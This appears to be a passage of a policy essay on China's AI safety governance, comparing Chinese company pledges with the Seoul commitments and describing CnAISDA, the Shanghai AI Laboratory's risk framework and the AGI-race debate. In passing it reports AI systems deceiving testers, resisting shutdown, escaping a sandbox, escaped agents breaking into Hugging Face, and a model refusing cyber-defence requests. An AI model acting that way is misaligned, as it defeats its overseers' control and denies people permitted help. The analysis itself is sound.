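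The CAC may also be updating the framework to keep its influence over AI policy, as Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests. That would give the agency some incentive to identify new risks every September, though the risks could still be real.

### What China's leaders have said since 2024

Thirteen days before version 1.0 appeared, Sheehan (2024) argued in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that worry about extreme risks was spreading from Chinese scientists to officials. An early example was Gao Wen, who ran a major AI laboratory and had lectured to the Politburo. In 2021, he co-wrote a paper warning that an AGI could keep improving itself until it far surpassed people, and that the default result would be catastrophe. That September, an expert committee of the science ministry asked for AI to remain "always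 under human control". Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative used almost the same words two years later.

Sheehan's most important evidence came from the Party's Third Plenum, a July 2024 meeting of top leaders that produced a blueprint for economic and social policy. Its decision included a call to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in the official English translation. Sheehan translates the phrase more literally as an AI safety "supervision and regulation system".

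The clause does not define *anquan*, so Sheehan looked at the surrounding text. The Party had placed the clause in a subsection on public safety, after food, drugs and biosecurity, and had dealt with AI-generated content elsewhere. He was confident that the clause was not about censorship. The placement is good evidence for that, but it does not show which disasters the leaders had in mind. The official commentary was little help. One explainer listed jobs, privacy and international relations, while an article in the *People's Daily* called for research on "frontier safety technology".

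Sheehan wrote the article when much was undecided, and told readers to watch for a Chinese safety institute and for regulations requiring developers to test for extreme risks. CnAISDA was launched six months later, but the known filing tests still don't cover those risks.

Xi's April 2025 remarks, which Chhabra and the Carnegie researchers used for different purposes, came from a Politburo study session. According to a translator's note from CSET, these sessions happen roughly every six weeks, and each includes a lecture by an outside expert and a speech by Xi. Xinhua publishes a summary for the public. The eight specialists in DigiChina's forum all read that summary and disagreed about how much had changed.

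Singer thought a good deal had changed. He called "unprecedented risks and challenges" Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far, and he expected regulatory action soon. Toner found the content familiar. The summary didn't mention large language models, agents or AGI, and the invited lecturer, Zheng Nanning, worked on computer vision. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI were somewhere in between. They wrote that the leadership had never before called AI risks "unprecedented", and that safety got a whole paragraph instead of the usual sentence or two. But Xi named no technology or scenario, and they thought the speech gave existing policy more emphasis but didn't change its direction.

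The other contributors wrote more about growth and competition. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, saw a plan to beat the United States through AI adoption, while Paul Triolo of the Center for China Analysis saw a response to American chip controls. Johanna Costigan, then at the Paulson Institute, thought Beijing would accept AGI as long as it was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms.

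Events later that year fit Wagner and Zhou's reading best. According to *AI Safety in China #23*, a Concordia AI brief, the revised Cybersecurity Law gained a clause on AI that created no new legal requirements. A standards body also issued the AI emergency guidelines Xi had asked for, but they mention frontier risks only briefly. This evidence comes from Wagner and Zhou's employer, though anyone who reads Chinese can check the law.

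Xi was more explicit in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, when he spoke publicly about loss of control over AI. Arcesati wrote in DigiChina's forum on the speech that Xi had already raised loss of control in January, at a Politburo session on future technologies in general. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group focused on the order of the speech. Safety used to come near the bottom of leaders' remarks, but Xi gave a prominent place to "inherent and secondary" risks and to an early-warning system. Lu attributed the change to Chinese models having nearly caught up with American ones, which made their dangers seem less distant. She left open whether the shift was "strategic or opportunistic".

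Arcesati thought the phrase "inherent and secondary" might mean that Xi was worried about flaws in model design. However, TC260 had been sorting risks under those headings in its framework before the speech, so Xi's speechwriters may simply have borrowed them. In version 3.0, the "inherent" heading covers models that deceive their testers, but it also covers biased data, faulty chips and the complaint about export controls.

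TC260 borrowed from Xi in turn. In the preface to version 3.0, it promises to seek answers to four "questions of the times" about AI. These are probably the four questions in Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026), an article about the Shanghai speech. The article's first question is how people should coexist with machines that think.

### How analysts weigh an official statement

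Most of these readings depend on the speaker's rank, how often the words recur, who they are meant for, and whether anyone receives a budget or a duty because of them.

Eight people wrote about a summary of one Politburo meeting because it involved China's top leaders. Trivium China's *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025) pointed out that no other subject in science and technology had received a second session. But leaders' statements are usually vaguer than committees'. Xi speaks of risks and challenges, for example, without the kind of detail TC260 can give, such as a disabled shutdown script.

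Repeated phrases are harder to interpret. Leaders have been asking for AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable" since at least 2018, and Sheehan thought that for years they mostly meant national security and control over the technology. "Under human control" has spread further, from a ministry's expert committee in 2021 to Xi's initiative in 2023, Shanghai in July 2026 and the White House on 24 September, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported. A phrase used by so many speakers in so many settings is probably settled policy, so an analyst learns very little from hearing it again and more from a newer phrase such as "loss of control".

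A text written for a government's own officials is usually better evidence of its priorities than one written for foreigners, because a government that misleads its officials will get the wrong results. Many texts are written for both audiences, however, such as Version 3.0, which prints the Chinese and the English in a single document.

Few statements on frontier risk give officials a measurable target. The AI+ Initiative does set one for adoption, calling for the use of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027. As far as the published documents show, no Chinese official has a comparable target for preventing loss of control.

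### Xi's speech and Chen's essay

State Security Minister Chen Yixin published his essay on AI on 13 September 2026, the day before version 3.0 came out. The essay is useful to compare with Xi's speech because Lee relies on Chen and MIRI relies on Xi.

| Check | Xi in Shanghai, July 2026 | Chen's essay, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Leader of the Party and the state | One minister |
| Repetition | "Human control" since 2023; "loss of control" since January 2026 | Political content has come first in AI rules since 2022 |
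| Audience | Foreign guests and the whole country | Readers of a Chinese magazine affiliated with the CAC |
| Budget or duty | None directly; calls for laws, monitoring and emergency response | None directly, but companies already have to censor their models |

According to Lee, Chen listed six categories of risk. The first was political security, where he described hostile forces using synthetic video and automated accounts for "public-opinion warfare", and warned that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring and more domestic technology, but did not propose slowing down. The Straits Times adds that Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as threats to China's critical infrastructure.

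Xi has a clear advantage in rank, and Chen in audience. The last row matters most for anyone who wants to know what a Chinese company has to do today, and Chen has the advantage there too, because regulators have been enforcing rules on his first concern for years. Xi's concern about loss of control has so far led to a non-binding framework and some guidelines on agents, which mention "operational loss of control" as a security risk.

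That does not make Chen's essay a better guide to what the leadership thinks. His job explains the opening, and the first category is only one of six. Within two days, a magazine affiliated with the CAC ran Chen's essay and a committee under the CAC published its account of models that resist being shut down, so it is hard to treat either text as the real view and the other as just for show. Officials can fear both a fake video of Xi and an AI agent that attacks a power grid.

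Hawks can justifiably cite Chen as evidence that political control comes first in practice, but not that Beijing doesn't care about AI escaping control, because his superior has publicly said otherwise. Cooperation advocates can cite Xi's speech to show that the issue has reached China's top leadership, but the speech doesn't show that he would accept a limit on Chinese models to address it.

### Whether the words are cheap

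Sceptics point out that such statements require no action. Xi can call for human control of AI and look responsible without stopping any training runs. The Global Times article about his speech went out in English through a press-release service, so at least some of the publicity was aimed at foreigners. In Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations rated China's willingness to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety as low.

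An analyst named Hart based a similar view on past talks. In Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), she said Beijing had used meetings under the Biden administration mainly "to gather information about the United States". Beijing often sent foreign ministry officials who lacked technical knowledge.

The usual reply to the view that these warnings are mainly for diplomacy is that much of the language appears where few foreigners will look. The Third Plenum's decision was a set of instructions to the Party, and Concordia AI reported that by early 2025 AI safety had also entered national plans for public safety and emergencies. China's arms control white paper was narrower than TC260's framework, although one would expect diplomatic documents to contain the strongest warnings if diplomacy were the main purpose. Concordia AI noted that the white paper raised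 the use of AI with dual-use chemicals but none of the other weapons risks. Version 3.0 of the framework appeared ten days before Xi's White House visit, but all three versions came out during Cybersecurity Week, so the timing needs no diplomatic explanation.

I think this reply refutes the idea that the warnings are only for show abroad. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that they commit the government to little, since a government can also write things for its own officials and not act on them. The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law is an example.

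Talks between the two governments offer another way to check. At the September summit, they agreed to hold the next meeting of a dialogue on superintelligence by November and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that such arrangements can end up as "a channel rather than a process" if the agencies behind them are not capable of the work. Hart advised watching whether China sends technical experts. Sending them would be a better sign than another speech, although engineers can also gather information, probably more effectively than diplomats.

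## Company safety pledges and China's AI safety institute

Companies train most of China's leading models, and in December 2024 seventeen of them signed a safety pledge that has no legal force. Signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu, two state telecoms firms and a ByteDance subsidiary. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, announced the pledge, and an industry consortium guided by the ministry ran it.

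The Chinese companies were following an example set in May 2024, when sixteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made commitments at a summit in Seoul about severe risks from their most advanced models. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them, although the organisers had approached others. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) argued that the Seoul text had probably inspired the Chinese one directly, and saw a "surprising consensus" among leading developers in both countries that AI needs safeguards.

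### The December 2024 pledge and the Seoul commitments

The table compares the main clauses of the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) with those of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024).

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | Chinese pledge, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Assigned roles and enough resources | A named leader and a specialist team |
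| Risk assessment | Before release and, as appropriate, before and during training | Throughout development and deployment |
| Limits | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples | "Realistic safety risk baselines" |
| If the risk stays too high | Do not develop or deploy the model | No equivalent |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) | By insiders and outsiders, for "severe and novel threats" | By specialists before each release or update, with a focus on reasoning and on fields such as medicine and finance |
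| Security | Protect unreleased models from hackers and insiders | Catch poisoned training data, encrypt user data, test infrastructure |
| Open-source models | No specific clause | "Appropriate safety measures" |
| Publication | Capabilities and limits, plus a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 | Capabilities, limits and safety measures, with no deadline |
| Research | Risks to society | Bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots |

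Most of the overlap is with a single paragraph of the Seoul text. That paragraph comes before the eight numbered commitments and lists "current best practices" that the companies agreed to follow, such as red-teaming, cybersecurity, public reports on what a model can do, and research on risks. Most of these practices have a Chinese counterpart, sometimes in similar words. For example, the Seoul companies promised to help with "the world's greatest challenges", and the Chinese companies with "the most pressing challenges faced by society".

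The Seoul companies' numbered commitments deal with catastrophic risk, and the Chinese pledge is much weaker on that subject. A Seoul company has to say in advance what level of risk it would not accept, and then hold back any model that it can't bring below that level. A Chinese signatory sets "baselines" that meet actual needs (符合实际需求 in the Chinese text), but never promises to withhold a model. The clauses on testing differ in the same way. A chatbot that recommends a fatal dose of a medicine would clearly fail the tests the Chinese companies describe, but the companies don't mention a chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent.

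Singer also noticed the missing red lines. He thought they were left out because Beijing wanted to look friendly to AI after its crackdown on technology companies, and red lines would have seemed too restrictive. Inexperience may be another reason, since few Chinese laboratories at the time had tested whether their models could help with weapons.

Singer also gave two reasons to take the pledge seriously. First, Beijing often issues a Chinese version of an idea shortly before joining the international version. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, for example, came out two weeks before China signed the declaration of the 2023 British AI summit. Second, the same consortium's voluntary pledge in 2019 and 2020 helped lay the groundwork for the binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

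Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit in February 2025, and MiniMax and 01.AI did. MLex (2025) reported days before the summit that Britain had updated its list of signatories with new names, including MiniMax. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent did not sign. It is still unclear whether the pledge will lead to binding rules. In a December Bloomberg column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) reports that Chinese officials have announced plans for legislation on the whole life cycle of AI.

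### The July 2025 version

CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, presented a revised pledge at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, with representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and another ministry think tank. This version came out under the name of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The first five commitments stayed the same in substance. A new seventh commitment covers international dialogue, shared lessons and public education about AI.

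The sixth commitment changed most. Under CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), companies will now assess how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields" and prevent abuse in "high-risk scenarios", which the text does not specify. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that the drafters also removed the references to agents and robots. They cut the phrase "uncontrollable elements" too, which was the closest the 2024 pledge had come to mentioning loss of control. The revision therefore puts more emphasis on misuse and less on loss of control. Yu could have been more specific, since he warned at the same session that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials.

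One sentence differs between the Chinese and official English versions. In the Chinese, the signatories recognise that promises of self-discipline are key to winning "society's trust" (社会信任), while in the English they want "the trust of the international community". The drafters clearly wrote the English for foreign readers. The clauses on testing and risk management match more closely, so English readers aren't missing a separate pledge.

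In October, Elmgren, Singer and Guest reported in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from this second round. It is hard to know what that absence means, because the published text is in the name of CnAISDA's member institutions and lists no companies. Concordia AI found a new CAICT website that showed five more companies, including the phone makers Honor and Vivo, joining the original seventeen, one of which was DeepSeek. DeepSeek doesn't seem to have publicly endorsed the new wording, but there is no sign that it withdrew from the old pledge. Moonshot is missing from both groups.

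### Colville's objection

Within days of the Shanghai conference, Alex Colville of the China Media Project published a rebuttal of the idea that Chinese and Western views of AI safety are converging. Colville called Singer's article "well-researched" but thought Singer had mistaken shared vocabulary for a shared purpose.

Colville's main evidence was the standard that companies use to prepare a chatbot for filing, which puts political security first. Ten of the pledge's seventeen signatories had helped write the standard. Two scientists who had written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan also contributed to it. The standard had been in preparation since at least February 2024, so the companies knew about it when they signed the pledge that December. Colville concluded that it is probably a fair guide to what the companies meant by "AI safety and security" in the pledge.

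The pledge promises red-teaming, but the standard's version of red-teaming is the bank of test questions. One sample set of questions, which a body involved in drafting the standard helped to produce, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and Taiwan's democratisation as a case of "undermining national unity". In the same set, academic research or public art can count as terrorism and extremism.

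Colville then asked three models a question most Western readers would find harmless: "can you recommend any Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programs?" Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1-0528 named no programmes and said that the government was working hard to preserve the culture of every ethnic group. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some, but added praise for official efforts and a reminder about "national unity and social harmony". When asked about democratisation in Taiwan, Zhipu's model denied that any had taken place.

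Colville's last argument was about values. The AI safety writer Benjamin Hilton counts authoritarian governments' use of AI to shape public opinion as a catastrophic risk. If Hilton is right, a Chinese company that follows the standard perfectly adds to that risk, even if it also tests for others.

This is a strong reason not to infer consensus from similar wording. Two companies can both promise red-teaming and then test their models for completely different things. CAICT, which runs the pledge, has since described a similar difference in a report that Concordia AI summarised. It wrote that foreign tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values.

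It is a weaker case for calling the pledge empty, which Colville did not quite do. Companies that must pass a filing have an obvious reason to help write the standard for it, whatever they think about loss of control. Two scientists worked on both the standard and the paper, but that could equally mean that the same people care about both subjects. The question about Uyghur culture tests only political control. A company can train a model to avoid Xinjiang and also to refuse to help with nerve agents, so a fair test of the pledge would have to include questions about dangers like nerve agents.

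The political controls were also patchy. In *_China_Chatbot_26*, a newsletter issue from the following week, Colville described asking the DeepSeek model the Uyghur question five times. It gave the official line three times. The other two answers were fairly neutral and even recommended the World Uyghur Congress, an exile group Beijing is unlikely to want a chatbot to promote. Colville used a copy hosted by an outside provider, without the extra filters on DeepSeek's own website.

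Colville also wrote in the same newsletter that, beyond what the state requires, Chinese researchers' definitions of safety are "much more varied". One set of safety questions, from Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, includes how to argue with a mother who says that boys can't wear skirts, and DeepSeek's model took the boy's side in its answer.

The word *anquan* covers two aims. The state enforces one through the filing process, while the other depends on what companies choose to do.

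Neither Singer nor Sheehan appears to have replied to Colville directly. The October article in AI Frontiers, which Singer wrote with two co-authors, repeated that the Chinese pledge closely mirrors the Seoul one, but added that a key indicator would be whether Chinese developers keep their promises. Whether they do is a better question than whether the wording matches, and Colville's objection does not answer it either.

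### CnAISDA from Paris to late 2026

When CnAISDA appeared in February 2025, even specialists could find out little about it. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* could not establish who led it, if anyone did, and found only a few mentions of it on Chinese social media. In June, Singer and colleagues supplied much of the missing information, using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language articles and Party documents.

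The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute has been traced to the British summit of November 2023, where Britain and the United States announced their own institutes. Max Tegmark's remarks at a Beijing conference the next June prompted several Chinese panellists to say they would welcome a Chinese institute. In July the Party's Third Plenum called for AI safety oversight, which some people took as encouragement. Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seem to have competed for the role, and some put up websites claiming to represent China's institute. In September, Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations with a name close to the Chinese name that CnAISDA eventually took. No announcement came for months, until CnAISDA's launch in Paris.

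The organisers formed a coalition instead of choosing a single winner. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Tsinghua is central, and CnAISDA's address and phone number are both there. The oddest member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, another industry ministry body, which does little work on AI but coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry association. Singer and colleagues guessed that it might provide administrative support, or argue for industrial growth among people who mostly care about safety.

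Nearly everything about CnAISDA in 2025 was aimed at a foreign audience. Its website was only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order. The document CnAISDA presented in Paris also differs between the two languages. The English version calls on scientists and governments to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version calls for early warnings (预警) about such systems but does not mention thresholds. Both versions mention red lines. A cooperation advocate who quoted the English as a Chinese commitment to thresholds would be overstating the Chinese text.

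CnAISDA also appeared to have no dedicated staff, research teams or budget, while Britain had given its institute £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. Singer and colleagues thought CnAISDA could still be useful as a point of contact for foreign institutes. Its members benefited too, because a successful launch gave people who worry about catastrophic risks more standing in China.

Government backing became clearer that July. Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre under the planning ministry, said in Shanghai that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". According to Concordia AI, no official had publicly confirmed this before. Singer and colleagues had suggested a month earlier that the planning ministry might be the sponsor, and Huo's appearance in Shanghai fits that suggestion. But in October Elmgren, Singer and Guest reported that CnAISDA still had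 no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website.

By July 2026, analysts were writing less about CnAISDA itself. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a report from the next Shanghai conference, Paul Triolo argues that foreigners were wrong to look for a single Chinese institute. The report describes a network in which the Shanghai AI Laboratory builds the technical tests, while Tsinghua and Zeng's Beijing institute work out which risks to test for. Triolo lists CnAISDA as one part of this network and does not mention it having its own staff or budget.

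Triolo was impressed by the laboratory but saw a conflict of interest, because it trains its own frontier models and would be evaluating its competitors. He found little public evidence that it can legally require access to a company's model before release, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve one. The British and American institutes also rely heavily on companies' cooperation, but they don't sell rival models.

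Alvin Wang Graylin attended the same conference and came away less hopeful. Graylin's section of the report says that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. Contacts close to the regulators described safety as security and control of information, as Colville had argued a year earlier. Graylin and Triolo may both be right, since Triolo was mainly describing the people who evaluate models and Graylin the companies that build them.

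Several people told Graylin that American chip controls make the problem worse, because a laboratory short of computing power will skimp on testing. That is plausible, but the laboratories also want the chips for other reasons, and nobody in Graylin's account promised to use extra chips for safety.

### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework

The best Chinese answer to the missing thresholds came from outside the companies. At the July 2025 conference, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with red lines and early-warning indicators for seven kinds of danger:

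- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research that runs without human control
- strategic deception
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

A technical report applied these limits to 18 leading models, Chinese and foreign. The testers used Inspect, software from the British institute, so researchers elsewhere can follow their methods fairly easily. Elmgren, Singer and Guest called the work a significant step forward, because earlier Chinese tests had covered dangers such as weapons and deception only to a limited extent. They added that evaluation in China was still far less developed than in the United States and Britain.

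Colville pointed out that the laboratory published its results in English and did not count politically sensitive answers as a hazard, although the regulators put them first in their own tests. Colville saw this as part of an effort at the conference to persuade foreigners that everyone agrees about AI safety. The laboratory may well have had foreign readers in mind, but testing 18 models for self-replication takes far more work than giving a speech about it, and the results are useful to Chinese engineers too.

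The framework is a guideline for developers, and the laboratory has no power to make Alibaba or DeepSeek adopt it. Concordia AI, which helped write the framework, is also one of the main English-language sources on it.

### What the companies have done

In the first year of the 2024 pledge, the public could see little of how companies were carrying it out. CAICT began collecting examples in March 2025, and by July its website had short summaries of 43 common practices. Concordia AI found the summaries "relatively generic", with no detailed insight into any one company. CAICT later ran its own tests on 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu and published the full results.

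Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases, apparently Chinese ones, from 2021 to mid-September 2026. Developers published a safety report with only 3.6% of them. She argues that this is changing, and lists steps five companies took in the weeks before her December column.

| Company | Signed the 2024 pledge | On the Seoul list by 2025 | Steps Thorbecke reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Yes | No | 81-page report on Hy4, with outside tests for frontier risks |
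| DeepSeek | Yes | No | Outside test of whether V4 Pro could escape human control |
| Zhipu | Yes | Yes | Security reviews of GLM 5.3 before a staged release |
| Alibaba | Yes | No | New guardrails; the more powerful version stays closed |
| Moonshot | No | No | Reduced cyber abilities in Kimi K3.1 Pro |

Tencent's pledge is the most substantial. When it launched Hy4 on 4 November, Tencent said it would release the model's weights and "system cards" (reports on a model's abilities and risks) within days (Tencent, 2026). Thorbecke writes that no major Chinese AI company had previously included independent tests of frontier risks in such a report. Chang (2026) reports in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* that Tencent also limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data to make attacks and harmful biological research harder. TC260 had recommended a similar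 measure in its risk framework. But because Hy4 is an open model, a determined user could try to train the missing knowledge back in.

DeepSeek's test sounds equally relevant, since it was about loss of control. But Thorbecke does not say who ran it or what they found. If the results stay private, they may help DeepSeek fix its model but will give outsiders no reason to trust it.

Alibaba's decision is the hardest to interpret because keeping a powerful model closed both prevents users from removing its safeguards and lets Alibaba charge for access. Chinese lab leaders told Graylin in July that Alibaba had become more closed for business reasons.

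The 2024 pledge probably had little to do with this burst of activity. Nearly two years had passed since the signing, and Moonshot took similar steps without having signed anything. Thorbecke attributes the change to arguments about AI risk abroad and to pressure at home, including the planned legislation and TC260's latest framework.

Incidents that year had also made the risks harder to dismiss. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, attributed the news that Kimi K3 had got around its sandbox to an American company, Frontier Security. The Straits Times attributed it to the British institute, so there may have been two such episodes. A DeepSeek paper co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warned that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". A Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found early signs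 of the abilities that could lead to loss of control.

Huawei signed a pledge to assess risks throughout development, but its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to pose the kind of risk that American companies were debating. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could feel those risks too, though he also acknowledged the need for balance. The pledge seems inconsistent with the idea that the risks can wait until China has caught up.

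### The Western record on the same promises

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments made one promise that anyone can check, to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. According to Elmgren, Singer and Guest, none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled its commitments by October 2025. MiniMax and 01.AI had some excuse for missing the deadline because they joined the list only days before it, but Zhipu had nearly nine months.

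Western companies did better, though the same authors call compliance around the world "patchy". The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) covers eight companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba. It records at least five published frameworks. Two companies had substantially implemented theirs, one was still doing so, and the institute could not tell how far two others had got. The top rating relies on companies' own survey answers, so it is weaker evidence than an outside audit.

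Signing a safety pledge has not kept Western models contained either. OpenAI signed in Seoul, but in July 2026 its escaped agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Afterwards, according to Kristy Loke's section of the Shanghai conference report, an American model refused requests for help with cyber defence, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did the work instead.

A fair comparison would therefore give Western companies credit for publishing more, and sooner, without assuming their models are under better control. Hawks can point out that Zhipu missed the only dated promise in the Seoul text. Cooperation advocates can reply that Tencent, which never signed it, has now published outside tests of the kind the text encourages. But a system card describes a model the company has already decided to release. The companies that signed the Seoul text also promised to say beforehand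 what result would make them hold a model back, and no step on Thorbecke's list includes such a limit.

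## Plans, spending and the question of whether China is racing to AGI

Whether a Chinese company would ever hold back a powerful model depends partly on how badly the company wants to reach AGI first and how badly Beijing wants it to. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation to Congress was a programme like the Manhattan Project to get America to AGI. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI".

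Critics quickly objected that the commission had not shown any such race. In almost 800 pages, the commissioners mentioned AGI only a few times, always while recommending that America build it. Their definition was also muddled, since it covered both systems as good as people and systems that beat the sharpest human minds at everything. Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that they gave no specific investment strategies either. None of this proves that China wasn't racing, but a country would normally want to know whether its rival had a Manhattan Project before starting its own.

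According to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI was already warning American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asking for billions of dollars in public money so that OpenAI could match it. One official concluded that the warning was a sales pitch.

In much of the argument since then, people have misunderstood each other because some use "China" to mean the Party leadership, others the companies that train the models, and others the country's stock of chips. The leadership could be fairly indifferent to AGI while a company works on little else, and a shortage of chips could hold back both.

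### What the Party leadership wants

In early 2025, ChinaTalk published an anonymous essay written as a debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic. They first discuss the Politburo's spring 2023 call to develop 通用人工智能, a term that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. The Believer thinks the call was a turning point. The Skeptic replies that a *People's Daily* article soon explained the term as AI that can handle many kinds of task, and described such AI as being at an early stage.

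The Skeptic also points out that the industry ministry then included the term in a funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects it described were to have data centres with 1,024 AI chips, at a time when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. The Believer's best reply is a February 2025 article by Gao Wen, the scientist who had lectured to the Politburo. Gao wrote that AI was in transition from "weak" to "strong" and called it a commanding height in the competition between great powers.

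The essay's author judged that the Skeptic had won the debate, especially on government policy. The author found no clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI soon, and found no national project to build it.

The AI+ Initiative, which the State Council set out in detail that August, fits this verdict. *China's Accelerated Rise in AI Power and Global Competition* lists its three targets: use of smart devices and AI agents above 70% by 2027, above 90% by 2030, and a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. It is unclear what the percentages measure. Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, took the 2030 target to mean AI applications across 90% of large parts of the economy. But if a phone with an AI assistant counts as a smart device, officials could report meeting the target without much change in factories.

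Singer expected the plan to fall short. Beijing was repeating the method it used for its Internet+ programme in the 2010s, when the government announced what it wanted and investors and local officials supplied the money. But venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups had fallen by nearly half in a year, to $4.7 billion in the second quarter of 2025, the lowest in a decade. Singer also argued that AI is harder to spread than food delivery apps were, because a chatbot needs months or years of development before it is useful to a hospital. China may not be ahead at spreading AI. According to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, surveys comparing adoption in China and the United States contradict one another.

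The State Council never mentions AGI in the AI+ plan, and ChinaTalk's Skeptic jokes that the name means AI plus "literally anything but AGI". The Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 is a better place to look for signs of a race to AGI because it covers everything the government wants to do.

The plan does mention AGI, in an instruction to "explore" ways of developing it. According to Transformer, the cautious wording shows that Beijing has not committed to any approach. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, a spring 2026 essay for ChinaTalk, Qian notes that the next sentence deals separately with "general-purpose large models". Since the planners already had a term for versatile chatbots, they probably meant something more ambitious by 通用人工智能 (AGI). But Qian also points out that the plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI, and concludes that Beijing is "AGI-curious,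 not AGI-pilled", meaning that it is interested in AGI but not convinced that AGI is coming soon or should be the priority.

The planners wrote about chips with far more urgency. In testimony published by Brookings, Kyle Chan told Congress that the same Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through American export controls, particularly on semiconductors. He described the effort to make chips at home as "Manhattan Project-like". So China seems to have a project of the kind the commission wanted for America, but its purpose is to make chips. Those chips would be useful to a laboratory trying to build AGI, and also to the army, carmakers and anyone else who fears being cut off from Nvidia.

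Transformer reported in spring 2026 that the Chinese government had made no concerted move to centralise the country's computing power, and described centralisation as necessary for a serious state-led attempt at AGI. The test is sensible, but it can only rule out a state-led race. The US government has not centralised computing power either. American companies built the biggest clusters themselves, and Chinese companies could try to do the same.

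In September 2026, Thompson asked a dozen specialists whether China and America see AI in the same way. Matt Sheehan said that Xi thinks AI helps a huge number of industries, and that it is now "far and away the technology they care the most about". That is a stronger claim than ChinaTalk's conclusion eighteen months earlier that AI was one priority among many. Thompson nevertheless placed Sheehan's remark under a heading that describes AI as one of several Chinese technology bets, along with cars and energy.

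Sheehan still saw a large difference between Americans, who fit each accident and each solved maths problem into a story about how close AGI is, and China's leaders, who look at new evidence without having decided where AI is heading. Jordan Schneider blamed science fiction, suggesting that people building AI in the West are working towards futures they read about when young. On Sheehan's account, China's leaders have no fixed view of AGI, so they could still come to believe in it fairly quickly if the evidence changed.

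### What the companies want

The companies are more openly ambitious. ChinaTalk's Believer quotes the heads of several:

- Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek: "Our destination is AGI."
- Yang Zhilin of Moonshot: AGI is "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years".
- Eddie Wu of Alibaba: AGI is the company's "ultimate goal", and because wages make up half of the world's GDP, achieving it would create the world's largest industry.

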